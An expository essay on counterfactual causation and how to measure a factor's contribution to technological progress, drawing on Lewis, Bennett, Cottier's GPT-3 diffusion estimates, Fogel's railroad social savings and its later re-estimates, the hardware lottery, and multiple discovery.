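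In Lewis's 1986 *Postscripts to "Causation"*, an event is fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at a different time or in a different manner. Suppose you shoot a man and he dies on Tuesday morning, but without your shot, one of seven other gunmen stalking him would have killed him on Wednesday evening. If his death is fragile, a death on Wednesday would have been a different event, so the death that did happen depended on your shot. If the same death could have happened on Wednesday, your shot was redundant.

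Lewis thought that such questions often have no right answer. When a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organizers should have postponed the performance, or cancelled it and scheduled another, and mean the same thing. People have never settled how much a performance can change before it counts as a different one, just as they have never settled the exact borders of Silicon Valley.

One way to remove the redundancy among causes is to treat every event as extremely fragile, meaning that any difference in how it happened would make it a different event. Eight bullets kill a man slightly differently from seven, so if we describe his death in enough detail, it depended on every member of the firing squad who fired. The same approach works for the tenfold row of the three-factor example, where any one of the gains in compute, algorithms and data was enough for the advance. If we describe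 the advance by its exact test scores, removing any of the gains would probably have changed it.

This reasoning counts far too many things as causes. Lewis imagines a gentle soldier on the squad who does not fire. A ninth bullet would also have made a slight difference to the death, so by the same reasoning the soldier helped to cause the death by not shooting. In another example, Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The food slows the poison and so affects when and how he dies, which would make the dinner a cause of his death. To avoid such results, we would need a strict standard for the firing squad and a lenient one for dinners. Lewis did not rule this out, but he called the task of explaining when to use which standard "not so much unfinished as unbegun".

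Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Williamson (2020), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, finds Lewis's criticisms of extreme fragility unpersuasive. Zolotarev (2026), in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, defends Lewis's criticisms and also argues that extreme fragility does not properly handle late preemption.

Lewis's later influence theory doesn't have to settle whether a slightly different shattering of a bottle would have been the same event, but it still counts trivial influences as causes. The gravity of a distant planet slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock, and so how the bottle shatters, as does the gravity of Billy's rock. Lewis replied that Suzy's throw usually makes a much larger difference, and that if Billy's made about as large a difference as hers, it would rightly be called a joint cause.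 That reply is sensible, but it makes causation partly a matter of degree. For an advance in technology, reporting how large a difference something made is then more informative than arguing over whether the difference was large enough to make it a cause.

### Hastening and delaying

Another problem with treating the date as part of the outcome is that something that delays an event can count as its cause. *Event-causation* (Bennett 1987) describes a forest that catches fire in June after lightning strikes it. Heavy rain fell in April, and without it the forest would have burned in May. If a fire in May would have been a different fire, then the June fire would not have happened without the rain, so the rain passes the but-for test even though it surely did not cause the fire.

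People do not object in the same way when something hastens an event. Lightning that burns a forest in May causes the fire, even if the forest would otherwise have burned in June. Bennett asks us to imagine hearing only that someone's movement affected when a stone fell off a wall. We could not guess whether observers would say the movement caused the fall, but knowing whether it made the stone fall earlier or later would help a great deal.

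Bennett argues that no version of the counterfactual analysis can accommodate the fact that hastening an event causes it but delaying it does not. If a misunderstanding delays a couple's reconciliation from March to June, it does not cause the reconciliation, so the March reconciliation that would have happened without it must be the same event. If a marriage counsellor brings the reconciliation forward from June to March, the counsellor does cause it, so the June reconciliation that would have happened otherwise must be a different event. The analysis therefore contradicts itself, because it requires the March and June reconciliations to be both the same event and different events.

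The asymmetry has exceptions, as Bennett acknowledges. A massage might dislodge a blood clot that would have killed a patient within ten minutes, but also start another process that kills the patient two hours later. The massage both delays and causes the death. Lewis preferred to count delayers as causes generally. He suggested that people hesitate to do so because a delayer often prevents an earlier version of the event, and they overlook that it can also cause the later one.

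In a history of technology, we can avoid this dispute by recording how many months earlier or later an event made something happen. The April rain delayed the fire by a month, and a laboratory that publishes a method before its rivals makes the method available earlier. We can agree on both facts without agreeing on whether to call the rain or the publication a "cause".

### Measuring acceleration

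The acceleration due to a factor is how much later the outcome would have happened without it. Haggstrom (2014) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom applying this idea to science. In Bostrom's view, a discovery makes information arrive earlier, and the discovery's value is the value of having the information sooner, not the value of the information itself.

This fixes much of the problem in the three-factor example. Suppose compute, algorithms and data each grow steadily, tenfold every six years. Effective compute then grows a thousandfold in six years, or tenfold every two years. If one factor stays at its starting level while the other two keep growing at the same pace, effective compute grows only tenfold every three years.

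| Rise that the advance needs | Date of the advance | Date with one factor frozen | Acceleration due to that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| Hundredfold | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Thousandfold | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 years |

The but-for test gave no credit to any factor in the first two rows, because the advance would still have happened by the end of the period if any one factor had been missing. But each factor made the advance happen a year or two sooner, which the test doesn't measure. These accelerations can't be treated as shares of a total, because in the tenfold row they add up to three years, although people waited only two years for the advance.

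The repair works here because the factors improved gradually. If all three gains had first come together in a single training run, and any one was enough, removing one would not have changed whether or when the advance happened, but it would have changed how well the system worked. We can measure that difference by comparing the systems that would have existed on a fixed date. In the gradual version, effective compute at year 4 is 100 times its starting level, but with one factor frozen it would have been only about 22 times. This comparison is often easier to interpret than a date, which depends on the threshold chosen for an "advance", such as the pass mark on a benchmark.

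### Four groups looking for the same thing

When several groups compete, nobody can say exactly when the others would have succeeded, so we have to work with averages. Suppose four groups work independently on a problem, each with a discovery rate of 0.25 a year. This means a group working alone would take four years on average, and its chance of success in the next month is the same however long it has been working.

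The four groups together have a rate of 1 a year, so the expected wait for the first discovery is 12 months. With one group removed, the combined rate is 0.75 a year and the expected wait is 16 months. So before anyone has succeeded, each group's expected contribution is to bring the first discovery forward by 4 months.

Suppose one group has made the discovery. The other three still have a combined rate of 0.75 a year, and the time they have already spent hasn't brought them any closer to success. Without the winner, the discovery would therefore have come 16 months later on average, not 4.

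Both figures are right. Before the discovery, each group has a one-in-four chance of coming first. If it does, it brings the discovery forward by 16 months on average. If it doesn't, removing it would have changed nothing, because another group would have won on the same date anyway. Its expected contribution is therefore

(¼ × 16 months) + (¾ × 0 months) = 4 months.

A funder deciding whether to support one of the groups should use the 4-month figure, since nobody yet knows who will win. A historian who knows the outcome should credit the winner with about 16 months and the other groups with none. The funder's decision should not be judged by the 16-month figure, because that would treat the luck of backing the winner as part of the plan.

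The actual gap can also differ a lot from the average. There is a 31% chance that one of the losing groups would have succeeded within six months of the winner, and about an 11% chance that all three would have taken more than another three years. If the historian finds that a rival already had a finished draft, the estimate should be based on that evidence instead of the 16-month average. With ten such groups instead of four, the winner would bring the discovery forward by only about five months on average, and each group's expected contribution, before anyone knew which would win, would be about two weeks.

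These results depend on the groups being independent, but real groups often wait for the same thing. Suppose that nobody can make the discovery until a new chip goes on sale, which takes 10.5 months on average. Each group then has a discovery rate of 2 a year. After the chip's release, four groups need another 1.5 months on average, so the expected wait is still 12 months, while three groups would need 2 months. Beforehand, each group can therefore be expected to bring the discovery forward by only half a month, and the winner's expected lead is 2 months. Someone who knew only that four groups took about a year, and assumed they were independent, would overstate both figures eightfold.

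When groups work on the same problem and its difficulty is unknown, a slow winner may deserve credit for a larger acceleration than a quick one, which never happens when the groups' success rates are known and constant. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and every group has a success rate of 0.4 a year if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. If one group succeeds after three months, the problem was probably easy, and the others would have needed about 18 more months on average. If the first success takes three years, the problem was probably hard, and the others would have needed about 37 more months on average.

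### How GPT-3 affected its rivals

The winner can also change how fast the others work, since a rival who reads about a discovery learns both that it is possible and how to make it. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model published in May 2020, is an example. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how similar models spread, using case studies of nine models including GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a network of broadly the same type, trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to predict text.

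DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. About two years after GPT-3, Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate it. Neither gap measures how much GPT-3 sped up progress, because both companies knew about GPT-3 and might have taken longer without it. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that DeepMind had already begun work on scaling up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

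In Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, the first step was to estimate when experts would have expected such a model. Cottier combined three estimates:

- Trends in training compute before GPT-3 pointed to June 2022, 25 months after its publication. This estimate got 30% of the weight.
- Models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted, and allowing for this brought the date forward to July 2020, only two months after publication. This got 50%.
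- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early. This got 20%.

The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. The individual estimates disagree widely, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which were judgment calls. Cottier noted that the interval should probably be wider, since the first two estimates came from the same data.

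Cottier started with the 11 months by which GPT-3 was ahead of expectations and lowered that figure to estimate how much it sped up rivals, partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. Cottier guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 had sped up the work of both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale, it would have taken six months for anyone else to make an equivalent discovery. This second figure reuses the first estimate, so it doesn't corroborate it.

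The study gives a plausible reason for such an effect. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but they seem not to have realized how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. They learned this from GPT-3. Most other organizations mainly lacked compute, which GPT-3 could not provide.

Publishing more would also have helped some rivals more than others. Cottier's best guess in *Publication decisions for large language models* is that open training code for GPT-3 would have saved two months for EleutherAI, an independent research collective that was building a smaller model, but only two weeks for Meta, which had more experienced engineers. A lack of suitable data, and of code to process it, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. Cottier was highly uncertain about all these figures. They also apply to a period when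 leading laboratories still published most details of how they trained their models, a habit that Cottier expected to weaken.

### When a short lead has lasting effects

If a rival would have produced the same thing six months later, the world gets six extra months of using it, and after that things may be much the same as they would have been anyway. In an interview that Cottier quotes, an OpenAI staff member took a similar view of the company's decision to delay the GPT-3 paper: "But it's months, it doesn't really count." A lead also tends to lose value as imitation gets cheaper. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, while OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million two years later.

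Bringing an advance forward by a month may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what else happens in that month. Sandberg (2018) gives several reasons why speed is valuable, one of which is that an event may be worth more if it comes before some other event. For example, a diagnosis is useful if it comes in time for treatment.

A lead can also have lasting effects if the rival would have produced something different. For example, two equally good programming systems for a new kind of chip might come out six months apart. The first attracts a thousand users, who write tools and tutorials for it. Newcomers choose the system with more tools, which brings still more tools, and ten years later almost everyone uses it. This is lock-in, where early choices make it hard to switch to an alternative, even one that would have been just as good. The lead was redundant for whether the chip got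 a widely used programming system, since there would have been one anyway, but decisive for which system that was. Describing the lead's effect as "six months of acceleration" would badly understate it.

GPT-3 is a milder case. EleutherAI copied many of GPT-3's training settings because it could not afford to search for its own. OpenAI let outsiders use the model through an online service without giving them the model itself, and AI21 Labs in Israel and Inspur in China adopted the same arrangement. It is hard to know how much OpenAI's being first mattered, since other companies also had commercial reasons to keep control of their models.

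GPT-3's design came first, but it was not the best. Cottier estimated that training a model as good as GPT-3 would take only about a third of the compute if developers used the balance of model size and data that DeepMind later adopted for its Chinchilla model. Meta kept GPT-3's size for OPT-175B because it wanted to replicate the original. People were therefore still copying GPT-3's design two years after its publication, long after a six-month lead would have run out. But DeepMind had already moved to a better design by then, so not everyone kept to the early choice.

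## Specifying the world without the factor

Cottier guesses that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind by six months, compared with a world in which DeepMind never learned of GPT-3. Many worlds fit that description. OpenAI might have trained the model and kept it secret, or spent the money on something else. Or OpenAI might never have existed, in which case some of its researchers would probably have worked at DeepMind, which might then have built such a model sooner. The size of the speed-up depends on which of these worlds we choose for the comparison.

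American railroads raise the same problem, since different ways of removing them lead to very different losses. If we delete them from 1890 and hold everything else fixed, the Midwest grows as much wheat as it really did but has no way to move most of it. If we let people adapt, they send the wheat by river and canal and farm less of the land far from water. We could also suppose a reason for the absence of railroads, such as nobody having managed to build a good steam engine. Then there would be no steamboats either, and moving wheat by water would be slower and more expensive.

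### Similarity and intervention

On Lewis's account, a claim about what would have happened under some supposition is true if it holds in the possible worlds where the supposition is true and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. Boris Kment (2010), in *Causation: Determination and Difference-Making*, explains what this resemblance involves. To work out what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button at a certain moment, we imagine a world that matches ours until about that moment and obeys our laws of nature afterwards. If Nixon was actually on the floor below, we imagine that a few extra neurons fired in his brain a minute earlier and that he decided to walk upstairs. We don't imagine him vanishing and reappearing beside the button, because that would be a large and conspicuous violation of the laws.

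This rule forbids holding everything else fixed, because events must take their normal course after the change, and farmers with unsold wheat would normally look for another way to ship it. It also forbids removing the steam engine if a smaller change to the past would eliminate the railroads. But it gives little guidance on how to explain their absence. A small accident could have stopped one railroad builder, but someone else would soon have built a railroad. Keeping railroads out of the country until 1890 would take either a long run of accidents or a deep change in technology or law, and it isn't obvious which departs less from actual history.

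Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed an alternative that uses interventions, as the Halpern–Pearl definitions do. An intervention fixes a variable's value regardless of its usual causes, so we don't have to explain how the factor came to be missing. It also means we can't reason back from the absence of railroads to the absence of steam engines. Nor can we remove the railroads in a way that affects the outcome by another route, such as a war that sinks the barges too.

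The two approaches disagree about an example that Kment takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A hydrogen bomb explodes in Detroit at noon, and its pressure wave destroys Ann Arbor three minutes later. One approach considers the most similar worlds in which Ann Arbor is not destroyed. Once the bomb has exploded, only an enormous miracle could save the town, so in those worlds the bomb never explodes and Detroit survives too. The destruction of Detroit therefore depends on the destruction of Ann Arbor, although it was plainly not an effect of it. The other approach considers an intervention that protects Ann Arbor but does not affect the bomb, so Detroit is still destroyed.

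For the history of technology, interventions are usually more practical, since they don't require an explanation of why the railroads are missing. But the answer's accuracy depends on how well the model represents people's responses. If it leaves out canal building, it will also leave out any canals people might have built in place of the railroads.

### Fogel's case against the indispensable railroad

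The economic historian Robert Fogel faced these choices in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), probably the best-known attempt to measure a technology's importance by imagining the world without it. Earlier historians had treated the railroad as indispensable to American growth, partly because it took most of the freight from canals and rivers. Fogel replied in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), the paper behind the book's second chapter, that this showed railroads were cheaper, but not that they were much cheaper. If a Chicago merchant makes nine cents on a bushel of wheat worth ninety, and the railroad cuts the cost of shipping it by two cents, the merchant's profit rises by 22%, so all the wheat moves to the railroad. But the country saves only $3.3 million a year, out of a gross national product (GNP) of about $12 billion.

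Fogel measured the social saving, the difference between what it cost to ship goods in a given year and what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads. In his 1962 paper, he estimated it for the about 15.7 million tons of wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from Midwestern markets to the East and South in 1890.

The calculation begins with freight rates. Carrying a ton of grain one mile cost 0.139 cents by water, against an average of 0.434 cents for the mixture of rail and water that merchants used. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail, but not by enough to cancel the difference in rates. At the rates Fogel used, the actual shipments cost about $87 million a year, and sending everything by water would have cost about $49 million. On this basis, the railroads added $38 million a year to the country's shipping costs.

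Water rates left out most of the drawbacks of boats, so Fogel put a price on each of them.

| Step in the calculation | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way, estimated from insurance rates | +6 |
| Moving goods between vessels, twice per trip at 50 cents a ton | +16 |
| Larger stocks of food in the East and South | +48 |
| Wagons to towns that were not on the water | +20 |
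| Canals and river works that taxpayers had funded | +18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The largest item covers the usual objection to water transport, that boats were slow and ice closed the routes for five months a year. Fogel argued that merchants could have coped by storing more food near their customers. He allowed for extra stocks equal to half a year's shipments, worth $297 million, and counted 6% interest on that value plus $30 million for storage.

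The estimated saving from railroads is about 0.6% of GNP, which Fogel rounded up to 1%. It is small because all the big Midwestern markets were on navigable water. If the only alternative had been wagons, which cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, the saving would have been around $4 billion, or more than a third of GNP. So the railroad's estimated importance varies more than fiftyfold depending on which substitute we allow.

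Fogel's book added the shorter trips from farms to the Midwestern markets. He could not sensibly hold these shipments fixed, because carting crops to distant water might have cost more than the crops were worth. For one estimate, he assumed that farmers would have abandoned land more than 40 miles from a waterway, and he counted the lost rent. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013), a re-estimate named after the book, reports his total for farm products as 2.7% of GNP, of which 2.1 percentage points came from these local trips.

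Fogel then let people adapt further by building 37 new canals, totaling 5,000 miles, and improving the roads. According to a review of the book by the economic historian Lance Davis, these changes reduced the 2.1% to 1.0%. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) reports that Fogel also roughly extended the estimate to all freight, without these adaptations, and got 4.7% of GNP.

Davis expresses the book's conclusion as a delay. Without railroads, Americans would have had to wait until 31 March 1890 to reach the income per head they actually had on 1 January. That fits the 1962 paper, in which Fogel estimated that a loss of 1% would have set the economy back about three months. By the same arithmetic, a loss of 4.7% would have set it back a little over a year.

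### Why later estimates are larger

Fogel regarded the social saving as an upper limit, because people could have adjusted in ways the calculation left out, such as growing more food in the East. Later economists have questioned this. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport let other industries grow and so lower their own costs, a benefit that the freight bill doesn't include. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 786-page mail-order catalogue of 1897 could hardly have reached as many customers by canal.

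Donaldson and Hornbeck kept Fogel's focus on farming but replaced the 40-mile rule with evidence from about 2,300 counties. For each county they calculated market access, which is higher when the county can trade cheaply with many people elsewhere. As the railroads spread between 1870 and 1890, a 1% rise in a county's market access went with a rise of about 1.1% in the value of its farmland. Removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut market access by 61% on average and the value of farmland by 63.5% (60% in the published version of 2016), an annual loss of 3.4% of GNP. Losing all American farmland would have cost 5.35% of GNP a year, so 3.4% is a large share of what farming could have lost.

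Fogel thought the new canals would have recovered 30% of the loss on local trips, but Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that they would have recovered only 13% of the total loss. The canals would have passed within 40 miles of many farms but given them much worse access to markets than the dense railroad network did. Better roads would have recovered 20%. Other responses could have increased the loss. Competition from railroads may have kept water rates down, and if those rates had doubled without it, the loss would have been 4.1% of GNP.

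*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) found much larger losses by dropping the assumption that businesses were already the right size. A manufacturer who can't borrow, or who keeps prices high, may stop expanding even though another dollar spent on labour and materials would produce goods worth more than a dollar. Railroads led such manufacturers to expand, and the country gained the difference. Fogel's method assumes this difference is zero. If it is positive, the social saving is no longer an upper limit.

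How much of this gain disappears depends on how many people would have lived in the United States without railroads. If the population had been the same, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower, on top of the higher cost of transport. But railroads also drew immigrants. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's main scenario, the population falls until the remaining workers are as well off as they actually were, which leaves the population 66% smaller and productivity 26.7% lower. If the country had lacked only its immigrants and their American-born children, about a third of the population, productivity would have been 14% lower.

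| Estimate | World without railroads | Annual loss (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, long-distance farm trade | Wagons only | Over 33 |
| Fogel, long-distance farm trade | Existing waterways, some wagons | 0.6 |
| Fogel, all farm trade | The same, with remote land abandoned | 2.7 |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, farmland | Existing waterways and wagons | 3.4 |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, farmland | The same, plus Fogel's canals | 3.0 |
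| Donaldson and Hornbeck, farmland | The same without the canals, but water rates double | 4.1 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, productivity | Population unchanged | 5.5 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, productivity | Population 66% smaller | 26.7 |

Statistical error is a minor part of the uncertainty about the railroad's contribution. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 99% confidence interval for their main estimate runs from 24.7% to 26.9%, but changing the assumption about population moves the estimate by 21 percentage points.

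Letting people choose which canals to build doesn't guarantee a small loss either. The preprint *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* models the years from 1830 to 1861 with profit-seeking firms that can build canals but not railroads. Output in the model is typically 45% lower than actual output. Railroads and canals in the model suit different terrain and make each other more valuable, and firms that consider only their own profit build a poor network.

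Fogel is still right that a technology can take over an entire market without mattering much. But his conclusion that the railroad did not matter much looks weaker, because it depends on assuming that the United States would have had the same population and equally efficient businesses without railroads.

### Compute and algorithms shape each other

Anyone who asks what AI would be like without the growth in compute has to decide what happens to the algorithms. The simplest option is to keep them as they are, but researchers chose many of them because they ran well on the available chips.

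In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes an idea as winning the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, even though researchers had the main training method, backpropagation, by the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and had deep networks for images by the 1980s. These networks depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly because data had to pass between processor and memory through a single channel. AI researchers' favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited systems built from logical rules. Neural networks took off only after researchers repurposed graphics chips in the 2000s.

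Hardware may have held back more recent ideas in the same way. Capsule networks were designed to handle rotation and spatial arrangement better than standard image networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that hardware built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect diffusion models for text generation, even though these might prove better in the long run. If compute had grown through another kind of chip, people might now credit different algorithms for AI progress.

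Algorithms also influence chip design. Hooker notes that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so designers want to be sure of customers and concentrate on the operations that existing neural networks use. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers deliberately create a market for chips that are not yet widely available by writing algorithms for them. A world without better algorithms would therefore probably have had fewer and different AI chips.

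Researchers also need compute to find algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the main training stage of the openly available models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and added up the compute behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The total for the transformer was about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no calculation, though some of these needed many chips at once. Among the rest, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year.

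Despite that growth, Barnett found that about half of the 36 sets of experiments would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible on no more than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Algorithmic progress therefore might not have stalled without more compute.

It is hard to tell whether half is too high or too low. The published experiments leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later tests on larger models, so a limit might have prevented more innovations than Barnett's count implies. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully and looked for methods that needed little of it. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the progress.

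In the three-factor example, whether compute passes the but-for test depends on what else would have changed without its growth. Compute failed the test in the hundredfold row because better algorithms and data were enough without it. Now suppose that half of the algorithmic improvements needed the extra compute to be discovered, and that each improvement gave the same proportional gain. Without the growth in compute, algorithms then bring only a 3.2-fold gain (the square root of ten) and the total rise is 32-fold, so the advance doesn't happen and compute passes the test. But if researchers had responded to the scarcity of compute by finding other methods worth a further fourfold gain, the total rise would have been about 126-fold, and compute would fail the test again.

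Without fast chips, researchers might never have found a given algorithm, even if it works just as well at small scale. How well an algorithm works at different scales is a separate effect that researchers can measure by experiment. It is therefore a mistake to imagine a world with today's algorithms but without fast chips and call the difference the effect of compute. That comparison shows only how well today's methods would work with less compute.

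### Can such claims be true or false?

There may be no fact about what would have happened without a given factor, because its absence can be specified in so many ways. There are countless possible histories without railroads, and the American economy does well in some and badly in others. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Anyone who calls the railroad indispensable is already making a claim about a world without it, so historians can't avoid such claims by refusing to discuss imaginary worlds. Leunig defends Fogel on the grounds that an explicit alternative gives readers something to check. Fogel studied the terrain as an engineer would and gave routes and gradients for his proposed canals, so a critic can argue that a particular canal would have run out of water or money.

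Evidence can also narrow the range of plausible answers. Merchants could almost certainly have shipped much more grain from the Midwest to New York by water, since they were already sending some that way in 1890, and the Erie Canal carried 3.2 million tons that year with room for 10 million. Fogel could also show that one doubtful number, what the railroads charged, hardly mattered. Even if they had charged nothing, the social saving on long-distance farm trade would have been only 1.3% of GNP. Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate gains some support from the size of the changes they observed. Market access in 1870 was on average 51% below its 1890 level, so a fall of 61% is not far outside what had happened.

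It is much harder to estimate how many people would have moved to a United States without railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg studied how Americans moved between counties when market access changed. This is a sensible guide, but moving from Ohio to Iowa is not much like emigrating from Germany, so a range of 5.5% to 26.7% reflects the uncertainty here better than a single figure.

Claims about AI differ in the same way. Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. So we know that graphics chips were not necessary for that result, and roughly how much other hardware they replaced. We have no comparable evidence on whether anyone would have invented the transformer by 2017 if graphics chips had remained a product for video games. The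 transformer experiments needed only one machine with eight graphics chips, so a modest shortage of compute would probably not have stopped them. But without those chips, far fewer people might have been working on neural networks, and nobody has a good way to estimate what they would have tried.

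## Independent discovery as evidence that others would have succeeded

A multiple discovery is one that two or more people or groups made independently. It gives historians evidence that the discovery would have been made without any one of them. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so biologists would have had the theory even if Darwin had never thought of it.

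If two people found the same thing and neither relied on the other, removing one of them would not have prevented the discovery. We can't infer from this what would have happened without something they both needed. The argument is much weaker when applied to discoveries in general. People often conclude that somebody else would have made the rest too because so many discoveries had more than one discoverer, but this treats the discoveries with two known discoverers as a fair sample of all discoveries.

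### Ogburn and Thomas's list and Merton's thesis

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, contains a famous list of 148 multiples, which are inventions and discoveries that two or more people seemed to have made independently. They include calculus, oxygen, photography and the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas explained such cases mainly by what people already had to work with. Once a society has boats and steam engines, somebody will probably put an engine in a boat, and if there are plenty of able people, it doesn't much matter who does it.

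The sociologist Robert Merton thought that most singletons, discoveries with only one known discoverer, would have been multiples, made independently by several people, if nobody had published first. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes the thesis of Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". When one scientist publishes a result, a second often drops the same project, so historians see only one discoverer.

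Merton's evidence included unpublished results by Henry Cavendish and Carl Friedrich Gauss that other people later found independently. Scientists also often complained that a rival had beaten them to a result, and many rushed to publish for fear of this. Merton counted at least 32 discoveries by Lord Kelvin that others had also made independently. Many other scientists were needed to match those 32, so Kelvin could be dispensable for each discovery and still be worth many ordinary scientists.

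This is good evidence that rivals are common, but Merton's hypothesis about discoveries in general is hard to test. When only one person is known to have made a discovery, a defender of the hypothesis can always suppose that there was an unknown rival. Merton called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

Lists of multiples leave out the discoveries that only one person made, so we can't tell whether the 148 cases were most of the important discoveries of their time or a tiny fraction. Historians are also more likely to notice a coincidence when the discovery is famous or the discoverers quarrelled about it.

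A search of the whole scientific literature depends less on which stories people remember. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, analysed over 55 million papers from the Web of Science citation database, along with physics papers from the American Physical Society. They used chains of citations to calculate two positions for each paper in an abstract space, the first close to the earlier work it builds on and the second close to the later work that builds on it. A large distance between the two suggests that the paper turned its field in a new direction. If two papers have almost the same second position, later researchers probably used them in the same way, so they may be the same breakthrough.

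Kim and colleagues compared this measure with the disruption index, an older score from −1 to 1 that is high when later papers cite a paper but not its sources. The index can be badly wrong when two papers report the same breakthrough, because a single citation from one to the other can move a score from 1 to −1. They found that the ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs.

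That suggests the method can find multiples that the older index misses. It doesn't show how common multiples are, because the ten papers were the most extreme cases out of millions. Kim and colleagues also count a breakthrough as simultaneous if one team published it in two papers, but such a pair isn't evidence that anyone else would have succeeded.

### Whether they found the same thing

Energy conservation is a standard example of multiple discovery, but the historian Thomas Kuhn doubted that its discoverers had all found the same thing. In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn describes "the rapid and often disorderly emergence" of experiments and concepts that scientists only later combined into the theory. If Kuhn is right, removing one of the supposed discoverers might have removed a piece that nobody else had.

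Independently discovered theorems often differ too. Whitty describes Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow as finding only roughly equivalent versions of a basic theorem about hard computing problems. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem on flows through networks in 1954, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in 1956. Thomas Clausen and Karl von Staudt share the credit for an 1840 theorem, but Clausen announced it in ten lines and may not have had a proof. Without von Staudt, mathematicians might have had the correct statement but no proof of it.

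The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for sums of powers, are a more convincing case. They appeared in a posthumous book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. The sequence is very specific, and historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent.

Even if someone else would have made a discovery, people might not have used it. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott each proved a theorem about groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Most of the theorem was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870, but mathematicians had overlooked it, perhaps because it was not much use until they had better tools.

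### Multiples by chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone could produce many multiples. Imagine a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded men, each of whom reaches up and grabs an apple at random. Some men have an apple to themselves, others find another hand on theirs, and nobody touches the remaining apples. If there are μ hands per apple on average, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands on them is roughly

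μ<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−μ</sup> / *k*!

The mean number of men per apple, μ, is 1 because there are as many men as apples. Price compared the results with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and Elinor Barber had studied.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's multiples | Apples in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 368 |
| 1 | – | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
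| 6 or more | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

The numbers are close except in the last row. Yet no apple in the model was bound to be picked, and 368 stayed on the tree. A long list of multiples could therefore exist even if people missed more than a third of the discoveries they could have made.

If we remove one man at random from the model, there is a 63% chance that someone else also had a hand on his apple and would have got it. This is true even though most of the picked apples, 368 out of 632, have only one hand on them, because each shared apple accounts for at least two men. Scientists may likewise find quite often that a rival has the same result even if most discoveries are singletons, which weakens one of Merton's arguments.

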